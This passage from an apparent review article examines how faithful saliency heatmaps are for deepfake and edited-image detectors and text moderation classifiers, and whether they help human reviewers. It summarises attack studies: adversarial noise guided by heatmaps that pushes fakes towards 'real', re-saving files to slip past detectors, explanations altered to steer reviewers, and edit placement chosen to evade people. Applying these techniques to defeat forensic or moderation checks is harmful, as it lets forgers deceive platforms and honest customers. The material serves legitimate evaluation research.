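A deletion test examines the marked regions themselves. Software ranks the regions of an image by heat, removes them one at a time from the hottest down, and runs the detector after each step. The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which goes back to *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). It is the average drop in the score:

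$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(s(x_0)-s(x_k)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the score, $x_k$ is the image after $k$ removals, and $L$ is the number of steps. If removed regions are filled randomly, the version in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also averages over many random fills.

In an invented example, the vase photograph has four regions and a "fake" logit of 3. Removing the crack lowers the logit by 2, removing the shadow by 0.6, removing the wall by 0.3 and removing the table by 0.1, regardless of the order of removal.

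| Order of removal | Logit at each step | AOPC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crack, shadow, wall, table | 3, 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 2.1 |
| Random (average of all orders) | 3, 2.25, 1.5, 0.75, 0 | 1.5 |
| Table, wall, shadow, crack | 3, 2.9, 2.6, 2, 0 | 0.9 |

A random map achieves an AOPC of 1.5, so the advantage over random is more informative than the raw score. That advantage is 0.6 for the best order, or 0.2 as a share of the total drop.

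If each region instead contributed 0.75, every order would score 1.5, so even a perfectly faithful map that coloured all four regions equally could not score higher than a random order. A detector that relies on the autoencoder artefact is close to this case. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) makes the more general point that the highest and lowest possible AOPC depend on the model, so comparing scores between detectors can mislead.

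### Judging explanation tools by the attacks they guide

The values used to replace deleted pixels can also distort a deletion test on forgeries. In *An adversarial attack approach for eXplainable AI evaluation on deepfake detection models*, Gowrisankar and Thing (2023) tested a detector based on XceptionNet that recognised 84% of their DeepFakes frames. They replaced the 15% of pixels ranked highest by each heatmap with zeros, random values or a blur. This should have lowered the detector's accuracy, but accuracy rose for all five explanation tools.

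A reverse test started with fully blurred images and restored the pixels that the heatmap ranked highest, which should raise accuracy. On Celeb-DF, another deepfake collection, the detector flagged 74.8% of the blurred fakes. Restoring RISE's highest-ranked pixels raised this to 97.2%, but restoring SOBOL's lowered it to 20.6%.

Gowrisankar and Thing conclude that deletion and insertion tests do not suit deepfake detectors. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they compared each result with the accuracy before any pixels were replaced or restored, rather than with the accuracy after replacing or restoring random pixels. If any filler raises the "fake" score, deleting random pixels should raise it too, and the difference between that score and the score after deleting the pixels a map highlights could still be informative.

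They instead judge an explanation tool by how well it guides an attack. The tool makes a heatmap of a genuine frame, and software finds the hottest of 100 segments. Using only the detector's scores, the software then adds faint noise to the same segment of the matching fake to push the verdict towards "real". A tool does well if the detector still recognises few fakes after the attack. The table gives the percentage of fakes recognised by each of two detectors, where F2F is Face2Face and FS is FaceSwap.

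| Tool | MesoNet, DeepFakes | MesoNet, F2F | MesoNet, FS | XceptionNet, DeepFakes | XceptionNet, F2F | XceptionNet, FS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 95.5 | 53.2 | 83.5 | 84.0 | 94.4 | 98.9 |
| SOBOL | 5.6 | 29.4 | 74.3 | 53.1 | 65.6 | 88.0 |
| XRAI | 5.5 | 38.3 | 72.1 | 57.1 | 75.6 | 89.6 |
| RISE | 88.1 | 29.9 | 20.7 | 58.5 | 72.3 | 88.4 |
| LIME | 71.7 | 19.9 | 45.9 | 61.6 | 80.0 | 92.1 |
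| Grad-CAM | 54.1 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 32.3 | 42.8 | 83.0 |

XceptionNet was a single model trained on all the kinds of fake, and Grad-CAM best showed what changed its score on every kind. The best method was different for each of the three separately trained MesoNet models, and RISE was best for one and worst for another.

This comparison also lacks a random segment, so the figures rank the tools but don't show that any of them is better than chance. The method needs the genuine original of every fake, and Gowrisankar and Thing expect it to fail on detectors trained to resist attacks. Tsigos and colleagues removed the need for an original by attacking the regions marked on the fake itself.

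Both approaches reward a map for marking places where faint noise works well, even if the original evidence was elsewhere.

### A detector that had learned the file format

Kuturin and colleagues kept the deletion test and added the missing controls. Their dataset has 169,751 genuine photographs from marketplace reviews and 16,776 images from ten image generators, with no product in both the training and test sets. Because about 9% of the images are generated, they report PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, on which guessing would score about 0.09 and a perfect detector 1.

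Their strongest early detector scored 0.9999, which they took as a sign that something was wrong. The marketplace had stored the genuine photographs as WebP files, whereas the generated ones were JPEGs. When they saved the generated test images as WebP too, the score fell to 0.7254, so most of the detector's apparent skill had come from recognising the file format. The scores of five public detectors changed by at most 0.07 after the same conversion. This is only weak evidence that the conversion does not ruin images for detectors in general, because none of the five had scored above 0.3 before it.

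To remove the shortcut, the team converted the generated training images to WebP and retrained the detector. The new detector scored 0.9976 on converted test images. On generated images in their original format, however, its median probability of "fake" was 0.0004, and it caught only 24.7% of them. A check of a few dozen files showed that the detector had learned a different shortcut. It flagged everything that had gone through the team's own conversion software, including genuine photographs.

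The repair that worked was to put both classes through the same final resizing and WebP conversion. Kuturin and colleagues had removed a set of hand-designed forensic features at the same time, so to separate the effects they trained all four combinations, three times each. On average, for files in their original formats, the shared conversion raised PR-AUC by 0.176 and removing the features made no difference. The best combination kept the features and scored 0.892.

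This repaired detector still responds to how a file was saved. Kuturin and colleagues saved 3,000 test images in eight ways, and the detector's verdict changed under at least one of these for 33.0% of all the images and 59.1% of the generated ones. A forger might therefore get a picture past the detector by trying a few formats. A heatmap would not warn a moderator about this, because it cannot show a file's history.

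### Seventeen maps against random noise

Kuturin and colleagues then tested heatmaps on the repaired detector. They ranked the patches of each image by heat, blurred them in stages until the whole image was blurred, and recorded the logit. They scaled each result by the difference between the original and the fully blurred image, so the advantages below can be compared with the 0.2 in the invented example.

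The test included three trivial controls: random noise, a blob at the centre, and a map of the edges in the photograph. Each of the seventeen maps other than random noise was scored by its advantage over the noise on the same image. The test used 200 photographs with a local edit and 60 wholly generated images.

The table shows the best-known methods, the controls, and the team's own "region ensemble", which combines three maps built from groups of similar pixels. A dagger marks an advantage whose 95% interval lies above zero. Pixel AP measures how well a map ranks edited pixels above unedited ones. The pointing score is the share of maps whose highest value is inside the edit.

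| Map | Advantage, edited | Advantage, generated | Pixel AP | Pointing | Seconds per map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RISE | 0.177† | 0.106† | – | – | 15.0 |
| Occlusion | 0.176† | 0.113† | 0.256 | 0.605 | 44.9 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159† | 0.078† | 0.360 | 0.420 | 2.2 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155† | 0.059† | 0.466 | 0.440 | 12.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.128† | 0.069† | 0.197 | 0.300 | 9.2 |
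| Integrated gradients | 0.119† | 0.069† | 0.180 | 0.170 | 1.0 |
| LayerCAM | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.164 | 0.080 | 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | −0.042 | 0.112 | 0.098 | 0.1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 | 0.183 | 0.205 | 0.2 |
| Centre blob | 0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 | 0.560 | under 0.1 |
| Edge map | 0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 | 0.650 | 0.3 |
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.075 | under 0.1 |

Twelve of the seventeen maps beat random noise on the edited images, and eight did on the generated ones. Chance cannot explain this, because with 34 comparisons and no real effect, fewer than one interval would lie wholly above zero on average. RISE and occlusion did best on both sets, which supports the view that heatmaps can contain information about a forensic verdict.

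Grad-CAM and its relatives, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, showed no advantage on either set. On generated images, Grad-CAM did worse than noise, with an interval entirely below zero. This is a concern for the many forensic tools that rely on it. However, the detector here is a vision transformer, and Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks. Kuturin and colleagues note that adapting it to transformers requires choices, such as which layer to use, that change the map considerably.

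Attention rollout came third in the deletion test, even though its maps do not depend on the only part of the detector that was trained to recognise fakes. That part is a small network on top of a public, general-purpose image encoder whose weights stayed frozen, and attention rollout uses only the encoder. Its maps would be the same if the small network had been trained to recognise cats, so it would fail a sanity check that randomised that network. Attention rollout probably marks areas that matter to almost any decision based on this encoder, so a high AOPC does not mean that a map is specific to forgery.

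Only 5 of RISE's 200 maps for edited images contained any positive values, so the table leaves out its location scores. The order of the patches was informative, but nearly every value counted against "fake". After min-max scaling, a moderator would still see red on the patch with the least negative value, even though that value also counts against "fake".

The averages for edited images also include many that a moderator would have no reason to examine, because the detector flagged only 75 of the 200.

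### The same test on a detector that missed most edits

By contrast, the detector from the failed first repair classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and none of the maps beat random noise on them. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that a ranking of heatmaps depends on both the detector and the heatmap methods.

Their figures are also consistent with the simpler explanation that the test could not measure much on this detector. The interval for occlusion ran from −0.57 to 0.23, and the one for RISE from −0.47 to 0.32. Both include 0.18, roughly the advantage each method had on the repaired detector. Scaling probably widened these intervals. If blurring the whole image barely changes the logit, dividing by that change turns small fluctuations into large numbers.

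*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) addresses a similar problem by comparing only images with equally strong initial detector responses. The same approach would help distinguish a poor heatmap from a weak detector response that leaves little to explain.

Other studies also suggest that a heatmap's faithfulness depends on the detector. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, examined Grad-CAM on two convolutional deepfake detectors. Because near-certain scores distorted the usual deletion test, Biswas used a measure based on ranking individual regions. Heatmaps were more faithful for generators whose fakes the detector recognised better (correlation 0.94). If this holds more widely, Grad-CAM is least reliable on fakes from unfamiliar generators, which are the ones moderators most need help with.

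How developers divide the training data may also matter. Shahid and Mehboob (2026), in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, trained a deepfake detector across five simulated organisations that shared model updates but not images. The detector's Grad-CAM maps were as faithful as those of an ordinary detector, or more so, unless the organisations held very different mixes of data. The maps then became incoherent and, on average, misleading about what caused the detector's score. They tested only four levels of unevenness, so the results give only a rough idea of how uneven the data must be before the maps fail.

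Grad-CAM does not always work on convolutional networks. On an industrial inspection task, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) measured the average score that remained as pixels were removed, so lower is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.486 on one convolutional network, against 0.498 for removing pixels in random order, and 0.544 on another, against 0.508. Attention rollout on a transformer scored 0.221, against 0.480 for random order.

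### Pointing at the edit

A moderator may care less about what drives the detector's score than about finding the edit. Many evaluations measure how well heatmaps locate edits, but the trivial controls did remarkably well on this measure. The centre blob had a pixel AP of 0.462, almost the same as the region ensemble's 0.466, which was the best of any map. The edge map scored highest on the pointing test at 0.650, ahead of occlusion at 0.605. Neither control uses the detector, so a good location score can simply reflect where people tend to put edits. This may also partly explain Nebioglu and colleagues' overlap scores.

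Much of the centre blob's success comes from large edits, which almost have to cover the middle of the picture. On the 8 largest edits, the blob scored 0.925 and the region ensemble scored 0.743. On 58 small edits, the ensemble scored 0.336 and the blob 0.290. Kuturin and colleagues give no intervals for these groups, but they found that the ensemble had a clearer lead on small edits in a larger test with the earlier detector. The ensemble may therefore be more useful for small edits, such as a painted-in crack, than its overall score suggests.

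The location scores and the deletion test often rank maps differently. Occlusion was among the best maps in the deletion test but had a pixel AP of only 0.256. Another of the team's maps divides the logit among patches according to how the network combines them. It beat random noise on both image sets in the deletion test, but its pixel AP was 0.138, lower than that of random noise.

The outlines used for scoring are not exact either, because they mark the area the editing tool was asked to change, and a tool can also change pixels outside it. In the median image edited with OpenAI's image model, 34.5% of the changed area was outside the outline, compared with about 1% or less for the other two tools.

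A platform must also decide what to do about missed edits. When Kuturin and colleagues scored every missed edit as zero, the region ensemble's pixel AP fell from 0.466 to 0.200 and the centre blob's fell to 0.175. They recommend showing moderators a version of the ensemble that blanks the coolest 80% of the map, as "a localiser, not an explanation". Across all 368 edits, blanking raised the share of heat inside the outline from 0.278 to 0.476 but lowered pixel AP from 0.486 to 0.434.

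### How much a win over random noise proves

The result of a deletion test can depend on what replaces the deleted regions. Kuturin and colleagues blurred them, which may favour their occlusion maps, because those are also made by blurring patches. They repeated part of the test on the detector from the first repair, using the image's mean colour instead of blur. The average advantage of one region-based map went from −0.755 to 2.359, and that of the region ensemble from −0.835 to 1.798. Even the centre blob's advantage changed from negative to positive.

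These reversals mainly show that the test was unstable on that detector. All the intervals included zero with both fillers, and a few images dominated the averages. The map that rose to 2.359 beat random noise on only 53 of 120 images. Kuturin and colleagues did not try mean colour on the repaired detector, so nobody knows whether the twelve maps that succeeded there would still do so. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, reports that results can also change with the size of the removed regions and with the class whose score the evaluators track.

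A map can score better than random noise and still mislead a moderator, because AOPC measures the overall ranking, while a moderator is likely to look at the hottest spot. Suppose a map of the invented example ranks the wall first, followed by the crack, the shadow and the table. Its AOPC is 1.7, above the random score of 1.5, but the wall, its reddest region, contributes only a tenth of the logit.

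Keeping only the marked regions is a stricter test. Zhang and colleagues applied it to EviDet's evidence map, and repeated both this test and the deletion test on a version of the detector that they had not trained to pass them. On that version, removing the top 20% of patches lowered the probability of "fake" by 0.404, while removing a random 20% left it almost unchanged. But keeping only the top 20% lowered the probability by 0.553, whereas keeping a random 20% did not lower it at all. The marked patches affected the verdict but were not enough to produce it without the rest of the image.

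The main version of EviDet also shows that a map can do well in a deletion test without using the detector's decision. One of the maps tested alongside Grad-CAM comes from a fixed formula that shrinks the photograph, enlarges it again and records where fine detail changes. Deleting the patches this map ranked highest lowered the probability of "fake" by 0.508, compared with 0.054 for random patches. The detector uses the same formula for one of its inputs, so the map is not quite a trivial control. But a developer who compared it only with random patches could easily mistake it for an explanation of the verdict.

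## Whether human reviewers catch what the tools miss

On many platforms, moderators review flagged photographs and can overrule the detector. This safeguard is useful only if moderators notice forgeries that the detector misses and the heatmap does not lead them to ignore what they notice.

### People and detectors on the same edits

Nebioglu and colleagues tested people on "exchanged" images, inpainted photographs with the original background restored, which had defeated most of their detectors. The 153 participants, from ten countries, each judged 20 images as real or edited, with no time limit, feedback or heatmaps. They correctly classified 71.6% of real photographs, 63.8% of inpainted ones and 56.2% of exchanged ones.

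People's accuracy on real and exchanged images combined was 63.9%, down from 67.7% on ordinary inpainting. Detectors' accuracy, measured in the same way, fell to about 55% on exchanged images. The paper concludes that "humans and machines fail together", but it compares the detectors' 55% with a different measure for people, the 56.2% of exchanged images that they flagged.

The table shows how often people and three of the detectors labeled each kind of image as fake. The detectors' rates for real photographs are derived from their published accuracy.

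| | Inpainted | Exchanged | Real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 63.8% | 56.2% | 28.4% |
| Hive Moderation | 83.4% | 10.2% | 0.6% |
| Sightengine | 86.2% | 12.0% | 1.0% |
| B-Free | 97.5% | 64.9% | 2.7% |

People flagged about five times as many exchanged images as the commercial services did. If these rates held on a single set of images, people would flag at least half of the edits Hive missed, even if they caught every edit Hive caught.

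Suppose 50 of 1,000 refund claims include an exchanged photograph. Reviewers with these rates would flag 28 of those 50, but they would also wrongly flag about 270 of the 950 honest claims.

A fairer comparison separates skill from readiness to say "fake". Nebioglu and colleagues use the sensitivity index

$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of fakes flagged, $F$ is the share of real photographs flagged, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each share to a position on a normal curve. People's $d'$ fell from 0.92 on inpainted images to 0.73 on exchanged ones. Under the usual assumptions, this corresponds to a fall in AUROC from 0.74 to 0.70. Hive's fell from 0.921 to 0.578. People therefore start out much worse than the commercial services but lose far less. B-Free beats people on both kinds of fake, with far fewer false alarms.

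The evidence that people and machines fail together is stronger for faces. In trials where the edit did not touch the most noticeable part of the picture, people's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 55.1% on portraits and from 61.7% to 56.5% on street scenes, but hardly changed on indoor scenes (57.9% to 57.3%). The autoencoder slightly redraws a face even when the forger has edited something else, and people seem to notice the damage. Restoring the original pixels removes that clue. People caught only 57.4% of the inpainted images with the least visible background damage.

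So people rely partly on the same trace as the detectors, at least when it damages a face. The paper also says faces explain people's remaining ability on exchanged images, but the figures do not support this, because accuracy on exchanged portraits was the lowest of the three.

### Whether they miss the same images

Average detection rates do not show how often people catch the forgeries that detectors miss. A person and a detector that each catch half of the forgeries might catch the same half or opposite halves. Nebioglu and colleagues do not compare people with detectors image by image, which would show the overlap.

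Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, compare people with language models on photographs like those submitted in consumer and insurance disputes. They collected 200 real pictures of damaged goods, spoiled food, receipts and similar subjects, and used six image generators to make 1,200 counterparts. They showed 136 adults without forensic training 20 images each, and gave all 1,400 to four language models that accept images, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The counterparts were wholly generated rather than edited, and nobody saw a heatmap.

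People flagged 65.4% of the generated images and 35.8% of the real ones. The models never flagged a real image but caught only 44.1% of the generated ones on average. Across images, the models' successes and failures correlated strongly with one another (0.66 to 0.84) but only weakly with people's (0.26 to 0.34).

The weak correlation is less encouraging than it looks. Each generated image received a verdict from only about one participant on average, so individual guesses add a lot of noise, which lowers the correlation. A reviewer who tossed a coin would have no correlation with any model, yet would be no help.

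Other results are better evidence that people catch some of what the models miss. On 18.8% of all the images, most of the models were wrong but most people were right. On another 15.2%, most of both groups were wrong. People also used clues that the models did not use. One participant judged a generated picture of burnt toast with fresh diced tomatoes to be fake, reasoning that nobody would serve the two together. All four models classified it as real with high confidence.

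People did worst on images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, flagging 48.5% of them. They flagged 35.8% of real images, which is the right baseline, so they could still tell the two apart to some extent, although Tan and colleagues call the 48.5% rate indistinguishable from chance. More time did not seem to help. Accuracy was 72.0% for the fastest fifth of answers, which took about 12 seconds, and 60.6% for the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes. Difficult images probably take longer, so the difference does not show that careful inspection makes people less accurate.

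### Where people look

Poletti and colleagues studied which parts of an image make people suspicious. They showed 100 people generated images from a set of 52 and asked them to click on one or two points that looked artificial and to explain why. Because every image was fake, the study does not measure how well people detect fakes.

Participants picked a person in the image 69.7% of the time, and faces and hands made up 62.3% of their selections. They clicked on the background less often when a person was present, and concentrated more on the face when that person was famous.

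The researchers turned the clicks into maps and compared them with maps from sixteen heatmap methods using cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same pattern). For each kind of written reason given with the clicks, the table shows the highest average score achieved by any combination of method and detector.

| Reason people gave | Similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Unnatural background | 0.18 |
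| Nonsense text | 0.22 |
| Perspective and lighting | 0.29 |
| Texture and detail | 0.38 |
| Shape and appearance | 0.38 |
| Odd behaviour by a famous person | 0.43 |
| Any comment on realism | 0.46 |
| Any comment on visual quality | 0.47 |

Similarity was higher when all the clicks were combined, and highest for images without people. These scores are hard to interpret because the study does not report a trivial control, such as the score of a completely flat heatmap. If the clicks evenly cover a share $p$ of the picture, a flat heatmap scores $\sqrt{p}$, which is 0.47 when the clicks cover 22%.

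The scores also measure how plausible a heatmap is to people, not how faithful it is to the detector. A low score could mean that the detector uses traces people cannot see, in which case reviewers and the detector would complement each other. It could also mean that the heatmap misrepresents what the detector uses. In both cases, a moderator would see a red area with nothing obviously wrong in it and might reject a correct verdict.

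### What a heatmap adds to a reviewer's judgement

*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of heatmaps in fake detection. In the experiments, 1,560 people without expert training each judged 18 faces without help and then 18 more with the detector's verdict, its heatmap or both.

Without help, people recognised 65.7% of real faces and 51.9% of generated ones. They caught only about one in four fakes from two of the six generators. Their accuracy improved when they saw the detector's verdict, but not when they saw only its heatmap.

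The design may have put the heatmap at a disadvantage. Participants who saw only the heatmap did not know which verdict it explained, and the display faded between the maps of ten different models over ten seconds. The fakes also came from older generators. Still, the result suggests that people benefited from the detector's answer rather than from the heatmap, and reviewers who improve by adopting that answer are not an independent check on the detector.

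Müller (2024) finds a similar pattern in a systematic review of 68 user studies of heatmaps, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. Of the 47 studies that included a condition without heatmaps, 55.3% found some benefit, 29.8% some harm and 70.2% no effect on at least one measure. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report several outcomes.

Whether heatmaps helped people depended more on the task than on the heatmap method. They helped most consistently when people had to judge the model, for example by checking whether it relied on a misleading cue, so they could help a developer discover that a detector responds to the background. They rarely helped when people had to classify the image themselves, which is closer to a moderator's job.

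Heatmaps usually helped most when the model was wrong in studies where people judged the model, but only when it was right in studies where they judged the image. Moderators judge the image, so heatmaps would help them least when the model's verdict is mistaken.

Several studies in the review found over-reliance, where people accept a model's answer without good reason. Heatmaps made people agree with the model more often but did not improve their accuracy, and sometimes led them to repeat its errors. One study found that heatmaps increased agreement with uncertain predictions and reduced it with confident ones. Heatmaps that looked sensible could be especially persuasive, and in another study, well-placed maps led people to agree with the model whether or not it was right.

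Expertise did not reliably protect people from error. Heatmaps usually did not improve doctors' diagnoses, and in one study they led doctors to find disease in healthy patients' images. They also did not help sonar experts classify images of mines. These results are the closest in the review to professional forensic work, but a forensic examiner can also inspect the file's history and run other tests. The experiments by Nebioglu, Tan, Boyd and their colleagues do not measure how well trained examiners or working moderators would do.

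### Heatmaps that expose a classifier's mistakes

The best evidence that heatmaps help people catch errors comes from photographs of ordinary objects. Folke, Li and colleagues (*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, 2021) used unaltered pictures that people identify easily but a classifier confidently mislabels. They asked 160 participants to predict which of two labels the classifier had chosen. When the classifier was wrong, the options were the true label and the classifier's incorrect one.

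Their regression results imply the following rates of correct prediction for a typical participant.

| Classifier's answer | No explanation | Heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong, natural adversarial image | 26% | 49% |
| Wrong, standard image | 28% | 44% |
| Right, standard image | 97% | 95% |

Without a heatmap, people usually assumed that the classifier would label an image as they did. The heatmap nearly doubled their success rate on adversarial images, but only to about 50%. They still did very well when the classifier was right, so they were not simply guessing. The maps probably helped by showing that the classifier was responding to something odd in the image.

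This advantage may not carry over to forensics. Anyone can see that a photograph shows an accordion, so a map that highlights something else is a clear warning. But a moderator looking at a photograph of a cracked vase does not know whether the crack is real. If the map highlights the wall behind the vase, the detector might be wrong, or it might have found a trace of editing that nobody can see.

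*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) tested people on photographs with adversarial noise, which had cut a classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 8.0%. It reports that explanations reduced the impact of the classifier's errors. But Müller lists the same work among studies in which heatmaps led people to agree with incorrect predictions. If an explanation makes a wrong label look reasonable, the error may seem less serious even though the reviewer hasn't caught it.

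### Reviewers shown altered explanations

No published experiment seems to have had people review suspected forgeries using heatmaps that an attacker had moved. In the closest test, which used text and tables, Li and Yin (2024, *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*) altered scores that supposedly showed how much each word or personal detail had contributed to a prediction.

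The researchers first recorded how people responded to ordinary LIME and SHAP explanations and trained a small neural network to predict those responses. They then adjusted the explanations' scores until the network predicted that people would make the decision the researchers wanted. This did not require access to the model being explained. The altered scores still had to support that model's recommendation overall, so that they would not openly contradict it.

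New participants each made 15 decisions with either ordinary or altered explanations. The alterations were meant to make participants' errors fall more heavily on one group, such as women in a task about income. This worked in three of the four tasks, on income, reoffending and biased text, but the effect was only marginally significant in the fourth, on toxic text. Participants rated the altered explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the ordinary ones.

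Persuasive text can have a similar effect. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that more than 200 participants trusted misleading written explanations of wrong answers almost as much as honest explanations.

Experiments with images give less clear results. Müller describes a study in which people guessed ages from photographs of faces, and distorted heatmaps made them no less accurate than normal ones. But the normal heatmaps had not helped either, so participants may have ignored both. Li and Yin also chose each alteration to produce a particular decision, whereas a distorted heatmap does not push people towards any specific answer. A forger who moves the highlighted area to an empty wall therefore cannot be sure that the moderator will overrule a "fake" verdict. Someone trying to discredit a genuine photograph may find it easier if the detector already labels it fake,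 since moving the highlighted area to a face or hand would make that verdict look more convincing.

### Choosing where to edit

A forger is more likely to get past a person by avoiding faces and hands, where people look first. Restoring the background matters more when there is a face elsewhere in the picture, because it removes damage that people might notice. In a picture of a cracked vase on a table, restoring the background would mostly help the forger evade the detector.

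Small edits are harder for both people and detectors to catch. People flagged 54.3% of exchanged images with small edits and 59.4% of those with large ones. The difference was much greater for B-Free, which missed about half of the smallest edits but only 1% of those covering more than 40% of the image.

Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what the image shows. Tan and colleagues' participants missed 43.1% of generated pictures of damaged electronics but only 29.1% of generated receipts. They also rejected 51.3% of real receipts, often because of creases and crooked text that are normal on thermal paper. Such mistakes would help someone who wanted to cast doubt on an honest customer's evidence.

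If the moderator sees a heatmap, the forger has another reason to edit areas it doesn't highlight. Müller reports that when heatmaps left out important features, chess players were likely to miss them too. A moderator might still notice Subramanya and colleagues' visible patch, but could easily miss a small crack that the heatmap doesn't highlight.

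## Whether the findings carry over to content moderation

Most of what platforms ban can be seen or read directly, so a reviewer can compare a heatmap with the content itself. For example, a moderator can usually recognise an insult, but may be unable to recognise a painted-in crack. It is often harder to decide whether the content breaks a rule, which depends on the platform's policy. A policy might allow a photograph of an injury in a news report and ban it elsewhere.

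Image forensics and content moderation overlap where a platform bans fake or deceptively edited images, so the forensic findings apply directly there. Platforms buy services such as Hive and Sightengine to detect such images, and the marketplace photographs in Kuturin and colleagues' study also fall within this overlap. It is less clear whether the findings apply to classifiers for hate speech, nudity or violence.

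Kuturin and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each RISE map. At that rate, one machine would take about 174 days to explain a million images, so a large platform will probably use faster methods or explain only the items that human moderators review.

### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act obliges platforms to give users reasons. Article 17, in the final text from the Council of the EU (2022), applies when a hosting service removes or demotes content, restricts payments or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. It would cover the removal of a product review with a generated photograph, but less clearly the refusal of a refund. The statement of reasons must contain:

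- the restriction and, where relevant, its duration and territory
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- any use of automated tools to find the content or make the decision
- the law or contract term involved, and why the content falls under it
- the ways to challenge the decision

A heatmap could help with the facts by highlighting a passage or part of an image, but it cannot name the rule or explain why the content breaks it. Article 17 also doesn't require an explanation of how the classifier arrived at its score. A moderator could write an adequate statement without a heatmap by quoting the offending sentence and the rule.

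A moderator might copy the words a saliency map marked into the statement of reasons without checking them. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires that statement to be specific enough for the user to appeal. If the map marked the wrong passage, the user would spend the appeal defending words that had little to do with the decision.

Platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on appeals and may not base those decisions solely on automated tools, though most small companies are exempt. Most larger services must also publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate each year. Article 15 sets out this duty but does not specifically require services to report how the tools perform under attack or whether their explanations are faithful.

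Outsiders can't easily check platforms' reasons against the moderated posts either. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public database, which has free-text fields for the facts and the explanation but does not include the moderated content.

Recent enforcement has dealt with how easily users can complain. *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Meta has four months from 30 November to simplify how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions.

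### Attributions over words

A text classifier splits a post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. An attribution method gives each number a value, and software adds up the values for each token. Integrated gradients works as it does on images, except that the baseline is often a set of zeros instead of a black picture. The display usually uses red for words that raise the classifier's score and blue for words that lower it.

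Suppose a forum bans private sales and a member writes, "Two concert tickets for sale. Message me to buy." Let $s$ be 1 if the post contains "sale" and 0 if not, let $b$ do the same for "buy", and let the logit for "private sale" be

$$4(s+b-sb)-2.$$

The logit is 2 if the post contains either word or both, and −2 if it contains neither. With $s$ and $b$ as the inputs and a baseline of zero, the methods give these attributions:

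| Method | "sale" | "buy" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing one word at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |

If a post contains two words that are each sufficient for the verdict, removing one does not change the verdict because the other is still there. SHAP and integrated gradients divide the credit equally between them. A method that looked for the fewest words sufficient for the verdict would mark only one.

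At least one organisation has used such attributions in moderation. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations. One organisation used integrated gradients in flagging malicious reviews, so that moderators could see which word had counted most. In the forum example, showing only the top word would leave out half of the evidence.

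Most of the explanations that Bhatt and colleagues heard about went to engineers checking their own models, not to the people affected by a decision. Two organisations also attacked their own moderation models to measure how much an image or post had to change before its label changed. For text, the engineers used word importance to choose which words to alter. *Exploiting Explainability to Design Adversarial Attacks and Evaluate Attack Resilience* (2023) applies explanations to hate-speech detectors for a similar purpose.

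### Two explanations of a harmful-content classifier

SHAP and integrated gradients agree in the forum example but often differ on real classifiers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) compared the two methods on a RoBERTa language model trained to recognise toxic comments from news sites. The model classified 3,762 of 4,000 test comments correctly (94%), but only 316 of the comments were toxic, so a program that flagged nothing would have scored 92%.

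The classifier missed 38% of the toxic comments but wrongly flagged only 3% of the harmless ones. Despite this gap, Dhara and Sheth take the similar totals (120 missed and 118 wrongly flagged) as a sign that it leans neither way.

SHAP usually attributed most of the prediction to a few explicit words. When the classifier was right, these were often insults, and the explanation was easy to follow. When the classifier wrongly flagged a comment, SHAP sometimes showed that it had relied on a single swear word or political term that was not abusive in context. A moderator could recognise that mistake quickly.

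Integrated gradients spread attribution over many more words. In one harmless comment, the three words with the highest values were "away", "war" and "to", which gives a moderator little to act on. Dhara and Sheth argue that this method takes in more context, especially in long comments. In abusive comments that the classifier missed, where the abuse was often indirect, the attributions were weak and scattered. Such attributions could suggest to a moderator that the classifier found no clear evidence, but could not show where the abuse was.

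These patterns come from selected cases, and Dhara and Sheth did not count how often each occurred. Their published examples also show the two methods on different comments, so some of the contrast may come from the comments themselves. They did not remove the marked words to see whether the score changed, so it is unclear which method was more faithful to the classifier.

### Explanations that leave part of a post unmarked

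A short explanation can be accurate and still leave out most of what is wrong with a post. In *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) studied this problem using personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. If a comment contains several insults, one may be enough to justify the verdict, so a minimal explanation can leave out the others. They point out that a user who sees this explanation may conclude that the unmarked insults were acceptable.

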